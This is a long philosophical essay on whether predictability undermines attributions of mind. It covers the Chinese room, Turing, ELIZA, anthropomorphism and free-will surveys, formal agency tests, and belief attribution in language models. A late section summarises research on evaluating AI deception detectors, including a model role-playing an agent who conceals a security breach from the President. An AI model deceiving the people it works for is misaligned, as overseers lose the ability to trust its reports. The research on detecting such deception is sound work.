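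The Chinese room argument assumes that asking Searle in English is a good way to find out whether anyone understands Chinese. Suppose the program's Chinese answers describe a childhood in Shanghai and a love of jazz, whereas Searle grew up in Denver and hates jazz. To predict those answers, we would need to attribute different beliefs and desires from the ones we attribute to him. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether anyone understands it, although the example doesn't prove that anyone does.

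Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story designed to produce a particular intuition, and complained that it works by making us imagine a program that is much too simple. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that any program that could hold a conversation in Chinese would need many layers of knowledge about the world, about the other person and about its own replies. When we picture a man shuffling cards, we can't see how that could be understanding, but we also can't see how nerve cells, none of which knows Chinese, could add up to understanding.

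Searle considered a program that copied the brain of a Chinese speaker neuron by neuron. He imagined a man carrying it out by opening and closing valves in an enormous system of water pipes, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. For Searle, internal organisation is never enough, but Block disagrees. He thinks that some systems run by a person who manipulates symbols would be intelligent if the causal relations among their states matched those among our mental states.

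On Dennett's account, Searle's room lacks something important, because its symbols have no connection with what Searle sees or does, much like the first thermostat's states before Dennett added the eye and the ear. If somebody passes in a note in Chinese saying that the floor is about to collapse, Searle may send back an appropriate reply, but he will stay where he is. Some of his critics therefore suggested putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only supply more symbols, and that the man inside still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

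This answer again looks for understanding in the man and not in the robot. If the robot reads the note, looks at the cracks in the floor and warns everyone else on its way out, its word for "floor" is connected to floors in much the same way as ours is. Searle can insist that the robot still lacks the brain's causal powers, but he doesn't say which powers these are, so we can't check whether the robot has them.

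## Do people stop seeing a mind when behaviour becomes predictable?

If a robot reads a note and warns everyone that the floor is about to collapse, the people who get out in time will probably say that it understood the note. The engineer who wrote its program may be less sure. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing said that how intelligent something seems depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little plan, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". So one person may think an object is intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

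Turing then described an experiment that he had tried in a rougher form. A poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a third man follows by hand. Turing thought the player might find it hard to tell which opponent he had. The man following the rules sees the same moves, but he presumably has no sense of facing an opponent, since he looks up each move himself.

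### Is intelligence like redness or like water?

Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". The philosopher Peter Millican takes this as a warning against prejudice, but Diane Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, argues that Turing meant that how people respond to a thing is part of what makes it intelligent. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. Colour is the usual example, since many philosophers think a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light.

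Proudfoot's reading would explain some odd features of Turing's imitation game. An interrogator types questions to two hidden contestants, a human and a computer pretending to be human, and has to say which is which. The computer does well if it fools the interrogator at least as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman in a similar game. Proudfoot (2020) points out in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that somebody who only wanted to test the computer's behaviour could have set it problems. Turing instead tested whether it fooled the interrogator, and he didn't want the interrogator to be an expert on machines.

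Proudfoot takes Turing's criterion to be roughly that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who may ask about almost anything. Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the test, so passing isn't required for intelligence. The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's impossibly large table of replies. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, compares intelligence to beauty and moral goodness, which on response-dependence theories depend on how things appear to normal people in normal conditions. The criterion therefore doesn't let everyone decide for themselves whether a machine is intelligent. The test also discourages interrogators from being too generous. In early rounds of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chat programs, judges were so afraid of mistaking a program for a person that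 they preferred to risk mistaking a person for a program.

Proudfoot thinks Turing treated free will in the same way. He wanted the schoolmaster teaching a learning machine to know nothing about its inner workings, and he was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if it did something interesting that nobody had anticipated. On her account, a machine acts freely if average teachers, while teaching it to generalise from experience, see it as the ultimate source of what it does. An action can then be free even if earlier causes determined it, just as a tomato can be red even though none of its particles is coloured.

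The comparison with colour seems to fail on the most important point. Somebody who learns why tomatoes reflect red light still sees them as red, so a theory of colour doesn't need to exclude physicists. But according to Turing, learning a machine's rules changes how intelligent it seems. If we exclude everyone who knows the rules, we settle the dispute in favour of the people who know less, and we need a reason to trust them more.

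Michael Wheeler (2020) makes a similar objection in *Deceptive Appearances*, where he distinguishes two kinds of response-dependent concept. On one account of redness, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. Water is an example of the other kind. People first picked it out by how it looks, feels and tastes, but something is water because it is H₂O. A sample of H₂O that didn't look or feel like water would still be water, and fool's gold isn't gold even if everyone thinks it is.

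Wheeler thinks Turing's concept of intelligence works like the concept of water. When a computer convinces the interrogator, we provisionally count it as intelligent, on the assumption that it has whatever internal organisation intelligence consists in. We can change our minds if we find out that it doesn't. Proudfoot declines to choose between this model and one that treats intelligence like redness, but Wheeler argues that what she says commits her to the redness model. On that model, an expert who denies that a machine is intelligent would be wrong merely because she disagrees with people who know less than she does. On Wheeler's model, she is wrong only if the machine really does have the right organisation. His model also avoids the possible circularity of explaining intelligence by an interrogator's judgement, which is itself an exercise of intelligence. Explaining redness by sensations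 doesn't raise this problem, because sensations aren't themselves red things.

I'm not sure Wheeler is right about Turing. In a 1952 radio discussion, Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, said that the test didn't allow anyone to "go behind the scenes and criticize the method", and Turing didn't object. Wheeler can reply that this was only a rule of the game. But Wheeler's version seems better as an account of intelligence, because the expert's knowledge no longer disqualifies her, and she may be the only person who can tell whether the machine is looking everything up.

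Wheeler also suggests that Dennett's definition of a believer is response-dependent, since it refers to what people can predict. If so, it is response-dependent only in a weak sense, because the intentional stance would work on a system whether or not anyone ever tried it.

### ELIZA's magic crumbles

The best-known description of someone losing the temptation to see intelligence in a program comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chat program ELIZA at MIT in the early 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched for keywords, split the user's sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", take the word "hate" from between them,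 and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a noncommittal reply, such as a request to go on.

In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer then sees a collection of procedures, each easy to understand, and thinks "I could have written that".

This sounds like Turing's second observer, but the explanation of ELIZA both lets people predict the program's replies and shows them how little it can do. If a user typed "you blorp me", the same rule would produce a question about why the user thinks it blorps them. Anyone who sees this has a good reason to stop crediting ELIZA with understanding, even if they couldn't predict a single conversation.

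The two effects are easier to separate with chess programs, because learning how a strong one works doesn't make it play any worse. When the chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He lowered his opinion of chess rather than raising his opinion of the machine. The computer hadn't shown a lack of ability, so this looks more like the reaction Turing described when he said that once we see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work".

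Weizenbaum also reported people who kept responding to ELIZA as if it were a person. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Eliza Archaeology project, 2024) quotes his later account of how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. One of them was his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months and must have known it was only a program. After a few exchanges, she asked him to leave the room.

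This is weaker evidence against Turing than it seems. She knew that ELIZA was a program, but she may not have known its rules well enough to predict its replies. She may also have wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, as someone writing a diary might. People can also be moved by something they don't believe has a mind, as they are by characters in films.

### Runaway clocks and erratic robots

Psychologists have mostly tested the other side of Turing's claim, that people see more of a mind in things they can't predict. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, proposed that people attribute minds to objects partly because they want to understand and control what is around them, a desire called effectance motivation. The idea is old. *Making meaning by seeing human*, a chapter by Waytz, quotes Hume's remark about people who don't know the causes of events and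 worry about their future, which Hume used to explain why they believe in invisible, intelligent powers. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley, another of the researchers, gives the example of a car. If it starts, you don't think about it, but if it won't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry with it.

In one experiment, people read descriptions of gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away when its owner presses snooze. Some read that the owner could program Clocky's behaviour, while others read a description that made it sound unpredictable. People attributed more of a mind to the gadgets that sounded unpredictable. This comes close to Turing's case of two people who disagree about one object, because both groups judged the same clock with different information. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave people an incentive to work out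 what a device would do. Brain scans suggested that people thinking about unpredictable gadgets used some of the same regions as people thinking about other people's minds.

In English, saying that a printer has "a mind of its own" more or less means that it is unpredictable, so someone can agree with the phrase without believing that the printer has a mind. The brain scans address this worry a little, but similar brain activity doesn't show that people had the same belief.

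Psychology's low replication rate is another reason for caution. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology experiments, and only 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result. The rate was even lower for social psychology experiments from the journal that published the gadget studies. Waytz and colleagues did find the effect in several different experiments, so I'd treat it as plausible but not established.

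Their last experiment complicates Turing's claim. When people were encouraged to think of a thing as human-like, it seemed *more* predictable and easier to understand, as Dennett would expect. So learning to predict something doesn't always make it seem mindless. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order at Josie's, and this presumably didn't make her doubt that he had a mind. Turing's claim is more plausible if we limit it to predictions made without mentioning beliefs or desires, such as those made by the man working the paper machine.

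Unpredictability may also make people notice only part of a mind. Psychologists distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes feelings such as pain and hunger. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) tested the hypothesis that people focus on something's agency when they want to predict it and on its experience when they want company. If that is right, a printer that jams at random should seem more capable of planning than of feeling. They noted that attributions of agency and experience had tended to rise and fall together in earlier studies, so a single score for "having a mind" could easily hide the difference.

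Friederike Eyssel and colleagues (2011) varied how predictable a robot sounded and whether people expected to interact with it. People who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot saw it as more human-like and were more willing to accept it. This fits the idea that we attribute minds to things we need to deal with. But the result doesn't show clearly whether people wanted to predict the robot or just paid it more attention.

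Francesca Ciardo and colleagues (2022) studied a much subtler kind of unpredictability. Each participant sat beside a humanoid robot, iCub, and the two pressed buttons in response to signals. Sometimes a person in another room controlled the robot's button presses, and sometimes a program did. The program varied its reaction times within the human range, but their overall pattern wasn't human. Participants had to say which was in control. They were right more often than chance when it was a person, but couldn't reliably tell when it was the program.

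People in this experiment were judging whether a human was controlling the robot, not whether the robot had a mind of its own. But the result shows how easily a machine can be made to seem human. A few lines of code that varied a delay by a fraction of a second were enough to remove a clue that people might otherwise have used.

### When people know how a chatbot works

Language models should be a good test of Turing's claim, because millions of people talk to them and have heard at least roughly how they work. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of recent research, warn that knowing a chatbot is a program may not stop users from responding to it as if it had a human mind. They compare this to seeing a face in a cloud, which you can keep seeing even though you know nothing put it there. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and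 Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation could just make the illusion stronger.

Familiarity doesn't seem to remove the impression of a mind either. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and 67% attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to it. People who used it more often tended to attribute more. If getting used to a system's behaviour made its mind seem to disappear, we would expect them to attribute less. But people who already find chatbots human-like may use them more, and frequent users may know nothing about how the program works.

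Knowledge seems to affect something close to what Weizenbaum called magic. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed more magical to them. This supports Weizenbaum's observation about magic as it applies to wonder. It's less clear that it tells us about minds, since people can find a conjuring trick magical without thinking the props are intelligent.

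Explaining how a language model works, unlike explaining ELIZA, does not make its replies predictable. Someone who has read ELIZA's script can work out its next reply by hand. Someone who learns that a language model computes a probability for each possible next token still cannot predict what it will say about a clause in a lease. Turing's second observer could both explain and predict the machine, but most people who have heard an explanation of a language model can only explain it.

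A direct test would show everyone the same conversation but vary what they learnt about the program. One group might learn nothing, another might get a general explanation, and a third might get enough information to predict the next reply. The explanations would need neutral wording, because telling people that a chatbot "merely" predicts the next word also tells them what to conclude. A fourth group could get an equally detailed explanation of how nerve cells produce speech and then answer questions about a person.

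### Jeremy robs a bank

The results look quite different when the predicted system is a person. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2005) asked students to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at a certain time, and he does. When asked whether Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, 16 of the 21 students who answered (76%) said yes. The figure was 68% when Jeremy saved a child instead, and 79% when he went jogging.

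The samples were small, so with 16 out of 21, the true share among similar students could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 90%. Nahmias and colleagues (2014) later told participants about a woman called Jill, whose brain scanner lets neuroscientists predict all her decisions before she is aware of them. Most participants still thought that she voted of her own free will, but they were much less inclined to think so if the neuroscientists could also change her decisions. The difference between predicting her decisions and changing them is roughly the difference between the neurologist and the man with the paralysing drug in the story about the £1,000.

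Other surveys seemed to show the opposite. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) described a universe in which everything that happens, including every decision, is completely caused by what happened before. They asked whether anyone in it could be fully morally responsible, and 86% of participants said no. But when they described a man in this universe who murders his wife and children, 72% said he was fully responsible.

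Dylan Murray and Nahmias thought that many people who deny responsibility in these surveys have misunderstood determinism. They asked participants whether, in a deterministic universe, what people want, believe and decide has no effect on what they do, an idea they called "bypassing". Participants who said yes were much less likely to attribute free will and responsibility, with a correlation of about −0.7 in one of their studies. On this interpretation, people are objecting to bypassing, which they wrongly think determinism involves, rather than to determinism itself.

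It is hard to tell which belief comes first. Someone may first decide that people in the universe aren't free, and then agree that their decisions make no difference. Some of the original questions were also ambiguous. A participant who agreed that decisions have no effect on what people "end up being caused to do" may have meant only that the decisions themselves had earlier causes, which is true in a deterministic universe.

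People who seem to think determinism is no threat to free will may also have misunderstood it. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) re-examined two of the classic surveys and found that many participants had read some indeterminism into the story. David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) had found something similar with imagined brain scanners. A participant who says Jill votes freely may be assuming she could still surprise the neuroscientists, although in the story their predictions are never wrong.

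These mistakes turn out to be extremely common. Researchers ran two preregistered studies with about 300 people each, using Nichols and Knobe's universe in the first and the supercomputer in the second. Nearly everybody passed simple questions about what the story said. Each participant then answered questions designed to detect one of three deeper mistakes:

| Mistake | Universe | Supercomputer |
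|---|---|---|
| Decisions have no effect on what people do | 91% | 43% |
| What happens would happen whatever anyone did | 90% | 67% |
| The future is still partly open | 57% | 71% |

These figures use the more lenient of two scoring methods, which is based on each person's average answer. Only about a hundred people answered each set of questions, but the rates are so high that the small samples hardly matter. In related research, nearly half of the participants who answered all three sets made all three mistakes, although the three can't all be true.

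In the first row, people were less likely to think that decisions made no difference when they read about one man robbing a bank than when they read about a whole universe. This may be because a particular person's reasons are easier to imagine, but the two scenarios also differ in other ways. A participant who makes the first or second mistake may deny free will because of bypassing or fatalism, and one who makes the third may grant it because he assumes a gap that determinism doesn't leave, so we can't infer from either answer what the participant thinks about determinism.

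### Can attributions be evidence?

Even if everyone in these surveys had understood the stories, their answers would mainly show how people use the words "free will". They could help us find out whether determinism conflicts with what most people mean by the phrase, but not whether Jeremy had free will. Turing made a similar point when he said it would be absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by taking a Gallup poll.

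The gadget studies would bear more directly on whether predictability rules out understanding if having a mind depended on how observers respond. But it can't depend on every observer's response, or Clocky would gain a mind when its owner lost the manual and could no longer predict what it would do. Proudfoot avoids this problem by counting only average interrogators who can question a machine about almost anything, and nobody in the gadget experiments could do that. Even then, it may be hard to say who is average. Freire and colleagues describe research in which stronger animistic beliefs made East Asian participants more likely to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion, and made Western participants more likely to attribute emotion, but not thought. If Wheeler is right, we don't have to decide which group's responses count, because anyone's first impression could be wrong.

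Even if minds don't depend on observers, we can use the experiments to judge how far to trust our impressions. If wanting to control unpredictable things makes us see minds in them, we would see a mind in an erratic printer whether or not it had one. Our impression would be no better as evidence than the father's opinion at the piano competition. Similarly, if we stop seeing a mind in anything once we know its rules, whether or not it has one, then the engineer's loss of interest in her robot is no evidence that it failed to understand the note.

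## How can one test whether beliefs and goals predict a system better than its mechanism does?

If an engineer's impression of her robot is poor evidence, she could test which of two descriptions better predicts what it does. One would give the robot a goal, and the other would list how it reacts to its inputs. This test would turn Dennett's criterion for being a believer into a comparison of hypotheses.

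### Forty to one

Suppose a mouse comes to the same junction ten times. There is cheese on the left each time, and the mouse turns left nine times. On the agent hypothesis, it wants the cheese and sometimes makes a mistake, so it turns towards the cheese with probability 0.9. On the device hypothesis, it turns at random, with probability 0.5 for each side. The two hypotheses give the sequence these probabilities:

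- Agent: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387
- Random device: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The first is about 40 times the second, so by Bayes' rule we should multiply our prior odds on the agent hypothesis by 40. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be nearly 98% sure that the agent hypothesis is true, but someone who gave it one chance in a thousand should still give it only about 4%.

A device that turns left nine times in ten, wherever the cheese is, would also produce this sequence with a probability of 0.0387, so the ten turns can't distinguish it from the agent. Ten thousand more trials with the cheese on the left wouldn't help. But if we move the cheese to the right, a single right turn favours the agent by 9 to 1, and nine right turns out of ten favour it by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1. The friend and the insurer in the story about the £1,000 differ in the same way, since only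 the friend's forecast changed when the woman's reasons did.

Moving the cheese does not rule out every other device. A mouse that just turns towards the stronger smell would also follow the cheese to the right. We could try a maze where the only route to the cheese first leads away from it, but somebody could then propose a device with a rule for that maze.

### Balloons in a grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares whole families of agents and devices at once. In its toy world, a triangle moves one square at a time on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device is a table that gives the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves for each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. An agent wants one of the four balloons and takes a best move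 towards it, except when it makes a mistake.

The observer doesn't know which table or balloon is the right one, or how often the triangle makes mistakes, and so averages over all the possibilities. If A is the average probability that the agents give to the triangle's moves, and D is the average for the devices, then with equal starting odds

P(agent) = A / (A + D).

The published log probabilities give these odds:

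| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route was better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it was longer and harder to explain by a table of reactions. The comparison shows which of two descriptions is better, but both may be bad. In the last row, a model that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have beaten the winning device by about 20 to 1.

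The result also depends on which agents we allow. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explained this better than an agent with a fixed goal, but an agent that could change its goal explained it far better than either. Allowing such agents seems fair, since people change their minds. When the triangle followed the walls, the device explained its movement better. Orseau and colleagues think "turn right when there is a wall in front" is simply a better description than saying that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. They may be right, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they tested.

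Their informal examples are more relevant to the argument from predictability. One is the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that picks moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the current position. Describing its mechanism takes an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes one line and predicts a lot. A system can therefore be entirely mechanical and still be easier to describe by its goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

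To make "simple" precise, one could halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. But anyone can redescribe an agent as a device by writing out its goal together with a general planning program. The device's description is then longer only by the fixed length of the planner, which limits how much more probable the agent hypothesis can become than the device hypothesis. Also counting computing time would remove this limit, but if the agent hypothesis's planning time is left out of the count, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest an extra penalty on goals. Nothing about the triangle determines how big the penalty should be, which is partly why they call their definition of agency relative.

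### A goal for every stone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that agents behave in a special way that a test could detect whatever the observer assumed. They suppose that the observer knows how likely a system is to give each possible response to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then imagines a world, which need not resemble the real one, and chooses an event in it that counts as success. If the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the observer may attribute to it the belief that it is in that world and the goal of bringing about that event.

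Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, because we can imagine a trivial world in which nothing the system does affects its chance of success, so all behaviours are equally good. We might therefore require the system's behaviour to be the *only* best behaviour in the imagined world. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic systems, and only those, can meet this stricter condition. A system that sometimes picks at random can't, because if its mixture of behaviours is best, each behaviour in the mixture is just as good on its own. For a deterministic system, we can always imagine a world in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible.

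This result is a problem for the view that determined systems can't have goals, but it gives little support to the opposite view. A stone can be described as having the goal of falling exactly as it falls. The mouse that always turns left can be described as an agent with an unshakeable belief that the cheese is on the left, whatever it smells. Moving the cheese makes that description pointless without refuting it because, as with Dennett's lectern, we have to know what the mouse will do before we can say what it believes.

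McGregor and colleagues accept that such attributions would rarely be useful, and say that their framework cannot yet rank one above another. The weights in *Agents and Devices* do rank them. An imagined world that specifies every move the stone must make takes at least as long to describe as the stone's behaviour, so it would start with a very low probability. It seems easy to find some belief and goal that fit, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which of these attributions are worth using.

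The framework is more informative about how attributed beliefs should change. Suppose a man has asked his wife to buy a light bulb and is 90% sure that she has. If they need only one bulb and a spare would cost him nothing, he will buy one on the way home, just as he would if he were certain that she had forgotten. More generally, the proof shows that after new information arrives, we can always keep treating an ideal agent as rational if we both update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and suppose that it hasn't succeeded yet, even when it may have. An observer who looks only at behaviour therefore can't always distinguish what an agent thinks is likely from what it thinks is worth preparing for. The rule can fail for agents with limited memory. The framework also treats believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar as the same as believing that the square of their number is 49, although a child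 might have the first belief without the second.

### If the ice were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently and they had a chance to find this out. It criticises tests that look only at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

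In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and there is cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it meant to go three times out of four, and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing left now gives the 70% chance. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the new ice, will set off to the left in order to end up on the right. A mouse that merely heads for the side where the cheese usually is will keep choosing right. This is a much better test than moving the cheese, because it separates reacting to the cheese from acting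 in order to get it.

If the mouse doesn't change its choice, though, it may be a device or it may not have noticed the ice. The experimenter has to judge what it has had the chance to learn, as Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs also requires. The experimenter also has to decide where the system ends. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs that learn by trial and reward. Once training stops, the program's way of choosing is usually fixed, so the agent is the training process and not the finished program. They think this helps explain where simple systems get their goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025)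 adopts their definition as an account of "functional" agency, which leaves experience out.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this method gives only a yes or a no, and that someone must first label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. They measure instead how much better a goal predicts each choice than chance does. For a choice between two options, the score is the average of

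ln P(choice) − ln ½,

where P is the probability from the best-fitting model of an imperfect agent with that goal. If the cheese is equally often on each side, a mouse that always goes to it scores 0.69, and one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19. The mouse from the junction, with its nine turns out of ten, would score 0.368 per turn. Over ten turns that makes 3.68, which is the natural logarithm of the 40 to 1 we started with. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 when the cheese keeps changing sides, as it should. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

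The observer still has to choose the variables and the candidate goals. The score also compares the goal's predictions only with chance, so a high score doesn't mean the goal predicts better than a good account of the mechanism would.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Mice in grids are much simpler than the systems people now argue about. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes this complaint about the experiments with the balloons. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine language models, from small ones like Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of problem:

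- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The model gets details such as age, blood pressure history and smoking, taken from a US health survey.
- Is this player a werewolf? The model reads part of a game in which most players are trying to find out who the werewolves are, and sees what one ordinary player could see.
- Which version of a social science experiment produced the higher average response?

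The researchers gave the model 500 cases of each kind and sixteen separate questions about each case. For three of the questions, the model had to say how likely the thing was, as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". For the other thirteen, it had to make a decision. One of these was simply whether to screen the patient, for example, and the rest set a threshold in one of three ways. The model might have to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease, treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless test, or decide on a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. All three should give the same threshold, because the bet is worth taking when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1, where p is the chance of disease.

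If a model has a belief about the patient, a single number z between 0 and 1 should account for all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability of saying yes to a decision rises with z according to

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), and α and β depend on the question. They estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in the other direction. The restriction to a rising curve matters, since with no restriction one could encode any behaviour at all in a single number, much as McGregor and colleagues found a goal for any stone.

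For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Giving each case two hidden numbers or using more flexible curves made no detectable difference. For the best models, the predictions also held when the researchers estimated the curves from two ways of setting the threshold and tested them on the third, or estimated them from two kinds of problem and tested them on another. Asking one of these models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening, but the strongest models mostly avoided this inconsistency.

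This is good evidence that one can predict these models' decisions by attributing beliefs to them, but the study had no rival model of the mechanism, so it doesn't show that beliefs predict the decisions better than the mechanism does. Anyone who ran the network many times on the same question could presumably predict its answers at least as well. Attributing beliefs lets one predict answers to new questions with little effort, which is also the advantage the Earthling had over the Martian.

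A critic could add that a spreadsheet would pass part of the test. If it calculated a patient's risk from a formula and compared the result with a threshold we typed in, one number would account for its answers perfectly. But the spreadsheet couldn't find a werewolf, so the range of problems matters as well as the consistency. The experiments also make the intentional stance easier to apply by telling the model what to aim for, whereas we usually have to work out what someone wants and what they believe at the same time. The tasks were all single yes-or-no decisions about text, and the model had to write out its reasoning before it answered, so it may often have worked out a probability and then applied the rule.

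In a further test on two of the models, the researchers had each model reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking what "the model" believes about a patient is therefore a little misleading, because two conversations with the same model can reach different conclusions. Knowing one conclusion still helps to predict the other, however.

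### Told that it is Qwen

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are more pessimistic in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a lie detector requires examples in which a model says something it believes to be false. They argue that we can rarely be sure that we have one, because models' beliefs "are not stable" and depend on context far more than those of animals or people.

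For example, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. It then said it was Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to say anything else without strong evidence or something close to a trick. They think it is better to say that the instruction changed what Gemini believed than that Gemini was lying, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In another case, the instructions cast Gemini as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured him that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novel would describe a character's. In role-plays of this kind, a message telling the model to stop almost always made it say that it was Gemini again.

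These examples don't contradict the results with the kidney patients, because Smolin and Wilder kept the information about the patient fixed and changed the question, while Smith and colleagues changed what the model was told about itself and its situation. A belief that predicts sixteen answers in one context can be absent in another. It is harder to say how far this differs from people, since none of these experiments tested people in a similar way and the examples come from a handful of models.

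Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's approach, and explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. We know roughly what a dog wants, so when it whines at the door we can guess what it believes. It may be trying to fool its owner about needing to go out, or it may just have learnt that whining leads to a run in the garden. To find out which, we could see what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. With a language model, we are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. In a plain conversation we have hardly any actions to go on either, because all the model does is talk. Models that write and run software or use other tools may be easier to interpret, because what they do can conflict with what they say.

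### Looking inside

Researchers often look for beliefs in a model's internal activity rather than its behaviour. They use a probe, a small program that learns to tell from that activity whether, for instance, the sentence the model is processing is true. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't tell from a probe alone whether it has found a belief. A probe that sorts true sentences from false ones might be responding to what most experts think, since truth and expert opinion nearly always agree. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not".

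Even a probe that tracks what the model takes to be true might have found acceptance rather than belief. A barrister accepts in court that her client is innocent, and plans what she says accordingly, whatever she privately thinks. Belief responds to evidence, whereas acceptance also changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and the stakes separately. The bets about kidney patients come close to doing this. The payoffs changed while the evidence stayed the same, and a single z still predicted the best models' answers, but the payoffs were only imaginary points.

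Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also describe research on electric fish, which sense objects by producing electric fields. Researchers had been applying signals that covered the whole fish, and they realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

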